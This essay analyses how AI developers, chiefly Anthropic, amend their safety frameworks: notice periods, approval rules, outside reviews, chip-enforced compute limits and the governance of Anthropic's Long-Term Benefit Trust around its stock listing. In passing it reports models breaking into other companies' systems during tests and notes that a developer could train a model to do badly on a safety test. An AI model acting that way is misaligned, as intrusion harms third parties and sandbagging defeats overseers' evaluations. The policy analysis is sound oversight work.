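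The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention the new wording. The change made little practical difference, because an hour's notice protects nobody. But Anthropic could relax the rule only because it was an ordinary part of the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A 90-day notice period that the board could amend in the same way would be just as weak, since the board could repeal it one day and raise a threshold the next. The notice period has to apply to changes to itself as well. Congress cannot pass an ordinary law to remove the delay on changes to its own pay, because that delay is in the Constitution.

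The company gives its customers more warning. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on October 8, 2026, the company announced a ban on cruelty towards its models that took effect 35 days later, on November 12. The comparison is inexact because customers need time to adapt to new terms, but it suggests that the company could keep an old rule in force for another month. California law does not require advance notice of a material change to a safety framework, since it lets developers publish the change up to 30 days after making it.

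Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including both redefined thresholds. This helps readers follow the policy, but the new definitions were already in force when the report came out.

### The security amendment of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment narrowed the list of people those safeguards had to stop from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

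A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines "sophisticated" insiders by access rather than skill, as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The change, which Anthropic called a minor revision of a footnote, meant that the standard no longer had to cover these insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the model.

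This table applies three possible notice periods to the amendment.

| Notice period | Takes effect if published on May 14, 2025 | Latest publication date for it to apply on May 22, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | June 13, 2025 | April 22, 2025 |
| 90 days | August 12, 2025 | February 21, 2025 |
| 180 days | November 10, 2025 | November 23, 2024 |

Even the shortest period would have kept the old footnote in force for three weeks after the launch. Version 2.1, which contained that footnote, had appeared on March 31, 52 days before the launch. Under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had about three weeks from that date to notice the problem and publish a correction that took effect by the launch, while under a 90-day rule no correction published after that date could have taken effect in time.

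Anthropic could then have met the stricter standard, postponed the launch or broken the rule. Version 2.1 also allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The standard may not have been compulsory for this model. Anthropic said at the launch that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

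The dates alone do not prove that Anthropic narrowed the standard for the sake of the launch, because a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to find mistakes in it. With a notice period, outsiders would have less need to determine Anthropic's motive. The amendment could not have helped with this launch, and if it was correct, it could still have taken effect in June.

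### Testing periods of 30, 90 and 180 days

Anthropic's revisions came much faster in 2026 than before. Version 3.1 came 37 days after version 3.0, and the next three versions followed at intervals of 27, 27 and 43 days. If the company had published each version on the date it actually took effect and then waited, the versions would have come into force as follows.

| Version | Published in 2026 | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
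|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | March 26 | May 25 | August 23 |
| 3.1 | April 2 | May 2 | July 1 | September 29 |
| 3.2 | April 29 | May 29 | July 28 | October 26 |
| 3.3 | May 26 | June 25 | August 24 | November 22 |
| 3.4 | July 8 | August 7 | October 6 | January 4, 2027 |

With 30 days' notice, Anthropic would twice have published a new version three days before the previous one took effect, a manageable overlap. With 90 days' notice, on July 8 the company would have been following version 3.1, with three later versions pending. With 180 days' notice, it would still have been following version 2.2, including the unilateral pause, with five versions pending. A long notice period therefore requires a company to group its changes and make them less often. Anthropic used to do this. Its earlier versions came 392, 167, 44 and 286 days apart.

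A notice period also has to be long compared with the time between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and then, 75 days later, Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 followed after another 111 days and Opus 4.6 after another 73. A company on that schedule with a 30-day notice period could publish a looser rule just after one launch and have it in force well before the next. A 90-day period would be longer than two of those three intervals, and a 180-day period would be longer than all of them.

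Unreleased models arrive faster. Anthropic finished training three of them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic can use such models for its own research without releasing them, so a designer who counts only public releases will make the delay too short.

Taken on its own, the July redefinition of the automated-research threshold is a useful test of different delays. Under a 30-day rule, the easier April definition would have applied until August 7 and covered the models of July 15, which METR thought might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a 90-day rule, it would have lasted until October 6 and also covered the next model to finish training. Under a 180-day rule, it would still have been in force on November 10, 125 days after the redefinition,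 when Anthropic made the declaration that Zinner quotes.

The choice of definition mattered because the measurements were close to the threshold of two. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A small change in the baseline can therefore decide whether the company has crossed the threshold.

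Invented numbers can show roughly how much each period would weaken the motive for a change. If an immediate release is worth 100 to the managers, and that value falls evenly to zero over 120 days as rivals catch up, a 30-day wait leaves them 75, a 90-day wait leaves 25 and a 180-day wait leaves nothing. The 120-day assumption is plausible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers even a six-week postponement substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But an honest correction loses value at the same rate, and a company bound by a 180-day rule could lose its whole lead while waiting to fix a mistake.

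A 30-day delay gives outsiders time to read a change to a safety threshold, but it could end before a planned launch. Of the three periods, 90 days looks like the best compromise, provided the policy also says that the looser threshold never applies to a model whose training began before the change was published. Otherwise, the company could hold a finished model until day 91 and release it under the looser threshold.

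Competition also pushes companies towards short delays. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* points out that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors, but Anthropic settled on 14 in November 2026. This wait applies to the use of a model rather than a change of rules, but the same pressure would act on a notice period. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait over time, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes its voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize. Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can presumably shorten the wait without even publishing a new version of its policy.

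### Tightening now and loosening later

A uniform delay would also delay improvements. Version 3.2 only strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's oversight, through outside reviews and regular briefings, and a 90-day rule would have postponed that until July 28 for no benefit. An asymmetric rule lets stricter provisions take effect at once and delays only looser ones.

Such a rule may discourage developers from experimenting with stricter safeguards. A developer that tightens a safeguard in March and finds in April that the change doesn't work must keep it for another three months. One remedy is a trial period. If the developer announces at the outset that the stricter safeguard will lapse on a certain date, the public already has notice, and the lapse needs no further delay.

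Deciding whether a change loosens or tightens the rules is harder, because a revision can do both. Version 3.4 mixed stricter and looser reporting rules, and version 3.3 raised one part of the threshold for novel biological weapons while lowering another. If managers decide which changes count as loosening, they will be tempted to describe ambiguous ones as clarifications. An independent reviewer would be more trustworthy but might not find a clear answer.

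A company can avoid most of this difficulty by obeying both versions during the notice period. If the old version permits the set of actions A and the new one permits the set B, the company may do only what belongs to both:

permitted during the notice period = A ∩ B.

The stricter parts of a change then apply at once and the looser parts wait, without anyone having to classify each part as stricter or looser. During the delay, a model would count as a biological danger if it met either the old definition or the new one. In the earlier capability index example, the standard was 16 points a year in April and 30 in July. A company progressing at 18 points a year would remain over the April standard, which would still apply until the delay ended.

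Sometimes keeping the old rule during the delay causes the harm that the change is meant to prevent. Version 3.4, for example, cut the required readership of the fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to spread through a growing company. Showing the reports to all regular-clearance staff would satisfy both versions, but it would spread the sensitive information for another 90 days. The change is looser as an oversight rule but stricter as a security rule. The policy needs a narrow exception for such cases, and somebody other than the managers should grant it.

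Obeying both the old and new versions also becomes unwieldy when several changes are pending. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic would have had to satisfy four versions at once on July 8. It would be simpler to allow stricter changes at any time and looser ones only on two fixed dates a year.

### Locking a rule for a fixed term

Deferred effect still lets people adopt a change today, whereas a fixed-term lock prevents any change to the rule until the term ends. The US Constitution contained a shameful example, a clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Article V barred any amendment to that clause before the same year. Locks protect atrocious rules as effectively as good ones, and this one held for two decades. Congress passed a ban in March 1807, and it took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

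An AI company could promise not to raise a threshold before a certain date, but if the promise is only a sentence in its policy, the board can delete it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest having the chips enforce commitments. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out of the chip. The owner would choose a set of rules, such as a limit on the total computation used to train any one model, and commit the chip to them for a fixed time. Until then, the second processor would block any operation that broke the rules, even if the owner ordered it. It could also prove to outsiders that the commitment was in force. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret key used to make these proofs, and could also disable the chip.

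Unlike a policy document, the lock would prevent managers from amending the rule during the term and make it hard to break. Petrie and colleagues propose that owners renew their commitments some time before they expire, which would avoid a gap between terms and ensure that a failure to renew warned everyone else in advance. If two rivals each wanted the other to commit first, they could take turns committing some of their chips.

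Petrie and colleagues, writing mainly about agreements between states, call these mechanisms rough sketches and are not sure that all of them are feasible. The processor can measure how much computation is used, but not whether a model is safe. It could run an automatic test during training and stop at a certain score, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. The chips also need security updates, and someone who can replace the software may be able to replace the rules. A company could also rent chips without the device. A fixed limit on computation also becomes less strict in effect as researchers learn to build more capable models with the same amount.

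### When delay fails

A notice period does little if it is shorter than the company's planning cycle. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, so it knew the new date weeks in advance. Managers who can plan that far ahead can publish a looser rule early enough for it to be in force when they need it. The trading rule has the same weakness when an executive can foresee bad news five months away. Linking the change to models that are not yet in training makes this planning harder, because managers would have to predict a model's results before training it.

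A long delay can also encourage companies to loosen rules too early. If a higher threshold would take effect only after six months, managers may adopt one now in case they want it later, perhaps while no model is close to the current threshold and few outsiders are paying attention. They could then withdraw the change if it became embarrassing and use it if it became profitable. Early decisions do have the advantage that nobody yet knows which model will benefit. To keep this advantage and limit the abuse, a policy could allow only one looser change to be pending at a time and restart the delay whenever the company edits it, as the trading rule does.

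Some corrections are too urgent to delay. A badly drawn threshold might block the release of a model that finds and repairs security flaws, or a testing rule might expose staff to an unforeseen danger. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency. If a policy has no such exception, managers facing a real emergency will probably ignore the delay, and they will find it easier to ignore the next time.

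A delay also does little for critics who have no power to stop the change. Under Anthropic's present rules, the board could let a change take effect after 90 days' notice even if critics had used that time to persuade the public, the staff and every member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust that it was wrong.

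## Choosing who must approve a change

An amendment rule decides who has the power to stop a change. Whoever designs one has to fill five roles, listed here in the order in which a proposal usually reaches them:

- Who may propose a change: if only managers can, nobody else can put a stricter threshold to a vote.
- Who must be told: people who hear of a proposal before the vote still have a chance to influence it.
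- Who is consulted: the decision-makers must hear this body's view, but they may ignore it.
- Who can block the change: it fails without this body's consent.
- Who can demand an outside review: this body can bring in experts even when the managers would rather not.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from 2024, quotes almost identical wording from version 2.0. So when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, the board had to ask for the trust's view but did not need its agreement.

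### Why consultation binds less than consent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board would approve 80% of the looser thresholds that managers propose, and that a trust would approve half of those. If the board only has to consult the trust, p, the chance of approval in the earlier model, stays at 80% unless the trust talks some directors round. If the trust must consent as well, p falls to 40%:

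p = chance that the board approves × chance that the trust approves what the board has approved.

A second approver therefore helps only if it would refuse some changes that the first would accept. A trust that always agreed with the board would leave p at 80%, even if the trust had a formal veto.

Managers can also resubmit a change after the trustees reject it. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of approval, three attempts would give them a 78% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.6³). The real chance is probably lower, because the same trustees hear much the same argument each time. Still, it is sensible to make managers wait, perhaps for a year, before they resubmit a rejected change without new evidence.

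Consultation has some force because it makes changes harder to seek, and because Anthropic's directors have a reason to listen to a trust that elects most of them. But Anthropic sets no minimum time for the consultation and does not promise to publish the trust's advice, so the directors could overrule a unanimous objection from the trustees without anyone outside finding out.

If changes require the trust's consent, the trust could also block honest corrections. An approver who would be blamed for an accident but not for a delay may refuse too often. A company can reduce this problem by letting the board tighten rules alone and requiring the trust's consent only to loosen them. If a change does both, the company can follow the old and new versions together until the trust agrees to drop the old one.

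Anthropic already requires the trust's consent for two other decisions. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models already create it.

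The board can remove either of these powers by amending the policy, which only requires it to consult the trust. Any amendment that reduces the trust's powers should require the trust's consent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that few of the commitments seem to matter, and that these include the points at which executives, the board or the trust can veto a big advance. But because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, thezvi concludes that the policy depends mainly on trust in the company.

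### Independence, information and time

Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are a good starting point for judging whether an approver is independent. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people cannot have a close personal relationship with anyone there. A director who owns shares in the company would fail the financial test. The reviewer should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation.

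An independent approver who knows only what managers choose to report will probably approve what those managers recommend. Anthropic now has to brief the trust regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. The board and the trust also receive staff comments on each Risk Report, so they can read criticisms that executives rejected.

Approvers also need to understand the material they review. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, added Paul Christiano to its board partly to strengthen the committee that reviews safety decisions. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests. People with this expertise have often worked for the companies they are meant to check, so whoever designs the approval process may have to accept less independence to get it.

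The approver also needs time before the decision. For an ordinary Risk Report, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed and then inform the board and the trust. If there is an outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company would like reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report, but does not yet require it.

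An amendment rule should also settle what happens if the approver does not answer by the deadline. If silence counts as consent, managers gain by submitting a long document late. Treating silence as refusal is safer because it gives them a reason to submit the document early and answer questions fully. Anthropic does this for reports that depend on marginal risk, which need explicit approval.

### Amendment rules at seven developers

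Developers differ in how much they publish about who has authority over their frameworks. The table quotes the operative words in Anthropic's policy and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The other five quotations come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Only the quotations from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta concern changes to the framework itself. The others concern safety decisions, compliance or reporting.

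| Developer | Operative words | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | The board must consent to an amendment, and the trust gives advice. |
| OpenAI | "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" | Executives decide on safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. |
| Google DeepMind | "appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Unnamed bodies review updates, and it is unclear whether they can block them. |
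| Meta | "We will update our Framework based on these observations" | Meta updates the text after monitoring released models. The sentence names no approver. |
| xAI | "regularly review our adherence with this RMF" | xAI checks its own compliance with its risk management framework. |
| Microsoft | "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit" | The company's ordinary procedures apply. |
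| Amazon | "report to Amazon senior leadership any evaluation that exceeds the Critical Capability Threshold" | Senior executives learn when a model crosses a threshold. |

Amazon's report goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the executive who leads the team that built the model. That may help the company act quickly, but it is a weak check. Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for risk, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine the actual risks or only the paperwork.

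Stelling and colleagues gave all five companies below OpenAI in the table 10% or less for risk oversight by a board committee. Unpublished procedures can still restrain a company's managers, but they give investors and customers no reason to expect the company to keep its promises.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board committee

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviews reports on a model's capabilities and planned safeguards. It may recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, according to the framework text that Stelling and colleagues quote.

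OpenAI (2025) describes a second check, the Safety and Security Committee, which the board announced in May 2024 to oversee major releases. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

Requiring the board's consent is a stronger check than letting the board reverse decisions, even though it has the last word under both, because a model can't be released until the board agrees. If the board can only reverse decisions, the executives' decision stands until the committee learns of it, gathers evidence and persuades the board to act, and by then customers may already be using the model.

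OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. This system can restrain the company, which has paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every decision.

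These bodies depend on the staff who prepare their evidence, and a company can reorganize its staff without amending its framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

A company can also avoid an amendment rule by putting its promises in another document. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its legal safety framework in California and, in summary form, in the European Union. It only partly overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Anthropic's amendment rule covers the Responsible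 Scaling Policy but not the Roadmap, which now holds many of its deadlines. A designer should therefore attach the approval rule to the promise, so that moving the promise to another document also needs approval.

### Calling in outside reviewers

Anthropic's trust can request a public or private outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Otherwise, a review is required only for heavily redacted reports on models over the automated-research threshold. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can decide that a report is redacted heavily enough to require a review. This is sensible because the other three cannot overrule the one who wants a review.

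The reviewers may publish their disagreements with Anthropic and criticize its redactions, as long as they do not reveal confidential information, but they cannot block anything. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold did not oblige the company to stop or change its plans.

The trust's power also covers Risk Reports but not proposed amendments, so it gave the trust no right to have experts test the July redefinition of the automated-research threshold before it took effect. Extending the power to amendments would add little burden.

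Both companies have since let outsiders look more closely. In September 2026 Anthropic hired METR to investigate incidents in which its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, employees could share confidential information with METR. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, so Anthropic could decline to continue.

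In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

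### What staff can see and report

Employees often know about a problem long before a trustee or an outside reviewer does. Anthropic relies on them to notice when a public Risk Report leaves out something important, which they can do only if they have seen the full report. Since version 3.4 narrowed access to protect sensitive information, the company has been required to show the full report to only 200 employees, while everyone else with regular clearance receives a minimally redacted one.

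The reason is fair, but the policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200, so managers could pick people who work on the launch. A fixed 200 also becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows, falling from 10% of 2,000 people to 2% of 10,000. Anthropic could let the trust choose some of the readers, or draw them at random from staff with the necessary clearance.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter, including those it found unsubstantiated. In March 2026 it also published a new reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

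An employee who thinks that an amendment serves the managers' interests may have no breach to report, however, because the board is entitled to amend the policy. The employee could speak publicly instead. Anthropic promises not to use *non-disparagement clauses*, contract terms that forbid criticism of the company, in a way that discourages current or former staff or job candidates from raising safety concerns. Such a clause also may not stop anyone from disclosing that it exists. This promise doesn't release employees from duties of confidentiality, so they may be free to criticize a decision but not to publish the test results that would support the criticism.

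### The annual review of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have caught the tests that Anthropic finished three days late under version 1.0, but would have no mandate to assess whether three months was the right interval. The July redefinition would pass this review if the right people had proposed it, the board had approved it after consulting the trust, and the company had recorded it in the changelog.

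This narrow check is still worth having because, without it, outsiders may not know whether a required consultation took place. The reviewer could make it more useful by publishing how long the trust had to consider each amendment and whether it objected, without judging who was right.

### Where approval fails

Suppose a new Anthropic model poses a serious risk, and the managers want to proceed because a rival's model is just as dangerous. If they admit that this comparison plays a major role in their decision, they face the most demanding approval process, in which both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. They could instead ask the board to remove that requirement, a change on which the trust could only advise. Or they could decide that the comparison does not play a major role, in which case the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report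 themselves.

The Responsible Scaling Officer decides what a phrase like "major role" means, and also helps propose amendments, approves decisions about models and receives reports of breaches. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having such an officer, the highest score of the twelve developers, but could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Under Version 3.4, the officer does both.

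Interpretation can even determine whether the amendment rule applies. In 2024, Anthropic's staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tests without first amending the policy, although it was unclear whether they needed to. In April 2026, Anthropic used a formal amendment to choose between two readings of the automated-research threshold, although the officer could arguably have made that choice alone.

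The board cannot approve every small judgement. Anthropic gave up specifying its tests in advance partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each change. As a workable compromise, the officer could publish important interpretations, and the company could follow the stricter reading until somebody who did not draft the policy approves the looser one.

An approver with a real veto may still give way shortly before a launch, when refusing would disappoint customers and waste months of work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August, after deciding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI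 wanted looser rules. The breach was a good reason to tighten them, and OpenAI described stricter requirements in November. But the people approving the new text already knew which model it might affect. Approvers can protect themselves by recording, before the final tests, which results would make them refuse.

Managers can also get their way by choosing the approvers. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI companies write their own standards, test themselves against them and interpret the results. Rost points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. The trust is a partial exception because its members hold no shares, but it could only advise on that revision. OpenAI's advisory group consists of employees, whose careers depend on the executives they advise. The Safety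 and Security Committee is further removed from those executives because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Bret Taylor chairs both that board and the board of the company it oversees.

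## Protecting the oversight body from the people it oversees

A veto over looser safety thresholds offers little protection if the managers it restrains can remove whoever holds it. Managers can usually weaken an oversight body without abolishing it, by leaving its seats empty, picking members who agree with them, withholding information, or rewriting the document that gives the body its power. The usual defence is *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a supermajority. Anthropic entrenched its Long-Term Benefit Trust in this way in 2023, then changed the balance of power around it when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

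### How Anthropic designed the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust's structure, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which have very little financial value and exist to let the trustees elect directors. At first the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, a majority. Each increase depended on the passage of time or on how much money the company had raised.

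The last step, giving the trust the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the trust gained this right in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date. Tying the schedule to fundraising was a good idea, because a company that raises billions is also likely to be building more dangerous models and facing more pressure from investors.

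Morley and his co-authors list three ways to amend the trust's powers. First, the trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one without the stockholders, but only until the trust could elect most of the board. Otherwise, the trustees could have enlarged their own powers with the consent of directors they had chosen. Third, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the powers without the trustees' consent, which Morley and his co-authors call a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees.

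The required supermajority rises over time. Morley and colleagues explain that the company would gain experience with the trust and would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful. They describe the trust as a modest experiment, and it makes sense to keep an experiment easy to correct while the stakes are low. The gain from escaping oversight (G in the earlier model) also grows with the company, so a fixed threshold would have offered less protection each year. However, anyone who wants to weaken the body will know from a published schedule when doing so becomes harder.

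Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the managers needs the support of fellow trustees, but not of the managers, to be reappointed each year.

Trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Both exceptions are reasonable, but managers who wanted to withhold information from the trustees would naturally use them as excuses. The lawyers' account mentions no independent person who would settle such a dispute.

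### The vote needed to change the trust

Anthropic had said only that changing the trust without the trust's consent required "sufficiently large supermajorities". The exact figures were in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes the relevant clause. Stockholders could meet the requirement in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its majority.

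| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by class: founders' voting common stock | majority | at least 75% |
| Separate votes by class: Series A preferred stock | majority | at least 50% |
| Separate votes by class: other voting preferred stock | majority | at least 75% |
| Or a single count of all voting power, leaving out Class T | at least 75% | at least 85% |

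The separate votes count as one route, so all three classes have to approve. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, and Series A is an early round of it. Besides the stockholders' vote, at least 75% of the board had to agree.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the seven founders hold 30% of the votes in equal shares, Series A investors hold 10%, later investors 50% and other employees 10%. Some investors propose abolishing the trust. Five founders, all the Series A investors and four-fifths of the later investors support the proposal, while the other employees vote against it.

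Under the single count, support comes to 21.4 + 10 + 40 = 71.4% of all votes, which is below both the old and new requirements. Under the separate votes, the five supporting founders out of seven hold 71% of the founders' stock. That would have been enough to pass the proposal before November 2025, but it fails under the later rule, which requires 75% of the founders' class.

If a sixth founder changes sides, support among the founders rises to 86% and the proposal passes the separate votes with only 75.7% of the total. The protection in this example is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 85% suggests. The other employees have no class vote of their own, so their votes don't affect the result.

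The board's vote was a stronger safeguard. Three-quarters of a five-member board means four directors, so at least two of the three chosen by the trust would have had to vote to weaken it. On a board of seven, it would take six votes, including at least three of the trust's four. The trust's directors could still be persuaded or badly chosen, but investors and founders could not outvote them.

A trust agreement, separate from the certificate, also governs the trustees, and Anthropic had not published it when the post appeared. The post's author thought most of the remaining danger lay in that agreement.

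### The new share classes at the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after a sale to new investors. Roberts's *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public* reports that they bought about 6% of the company for about $100 billion. Anthropic's prospectus for the sale, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
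|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and other stockholders | one vote per share on general matters |
| N | mainly strategic business partners | nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | a company that the seven co-founders own | a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | only certain limited matters |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | the election and removal of a majority of the board |

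The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore cast about 56.5% of the votes on general matters (50.1% from the Class F share and 4 × 1.6% from their ordinary shares) while owning about 13% of the Class A stock. They can also choose the directors whom the trust does not.

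The founders are both owners and managers. They include the chief executive, the president and the heads of computing and science, all people the trust is supposed to check. The founders cannot vote to elect or remove the trust's directors, so they cannot dismiss one they find troublesome.

Anthropic's founders may be able to overrule the trust with employees' help. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the two groups together can do so. This fits an earlier report, relayed in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that the employees' shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The old figure of 85% comes from Anthropic's charter before the listing, so it may no longer apply.

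If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors towards employees. Employees could act as a check on the founders, since many joined because of the company's stated mission and they know more about its models than any investor does. But they own ordinary shares whose price would rise with a profitable launch, and the founders are their bosses. An employee vote protects the trust best if the ballot is secret and the trustees can put their case to the staff beforehand.

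Founder control has no set end date. Business Standard reported in September that it would last as long as three of the seven founders kept a minimum number of shares. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If one group faces election each year, a hostile investor would need at least two elections to replace most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after founder control ends.

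Until then, managers also have some influence over who joins the board. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on its nominating committee.

An outsider could also remove an oversight body by buying the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duties to stockholders left them little choice but to sell, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests, and four of Anthropic's founders can now vote down a sale that needs a general stockholder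 vote. The older charter gave the trust five days to intervene before anyone transferred stock with half or more of the votes. Five days is very little time to stop a deal that may have taken months to negotiate.

### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, predates the listing. It points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

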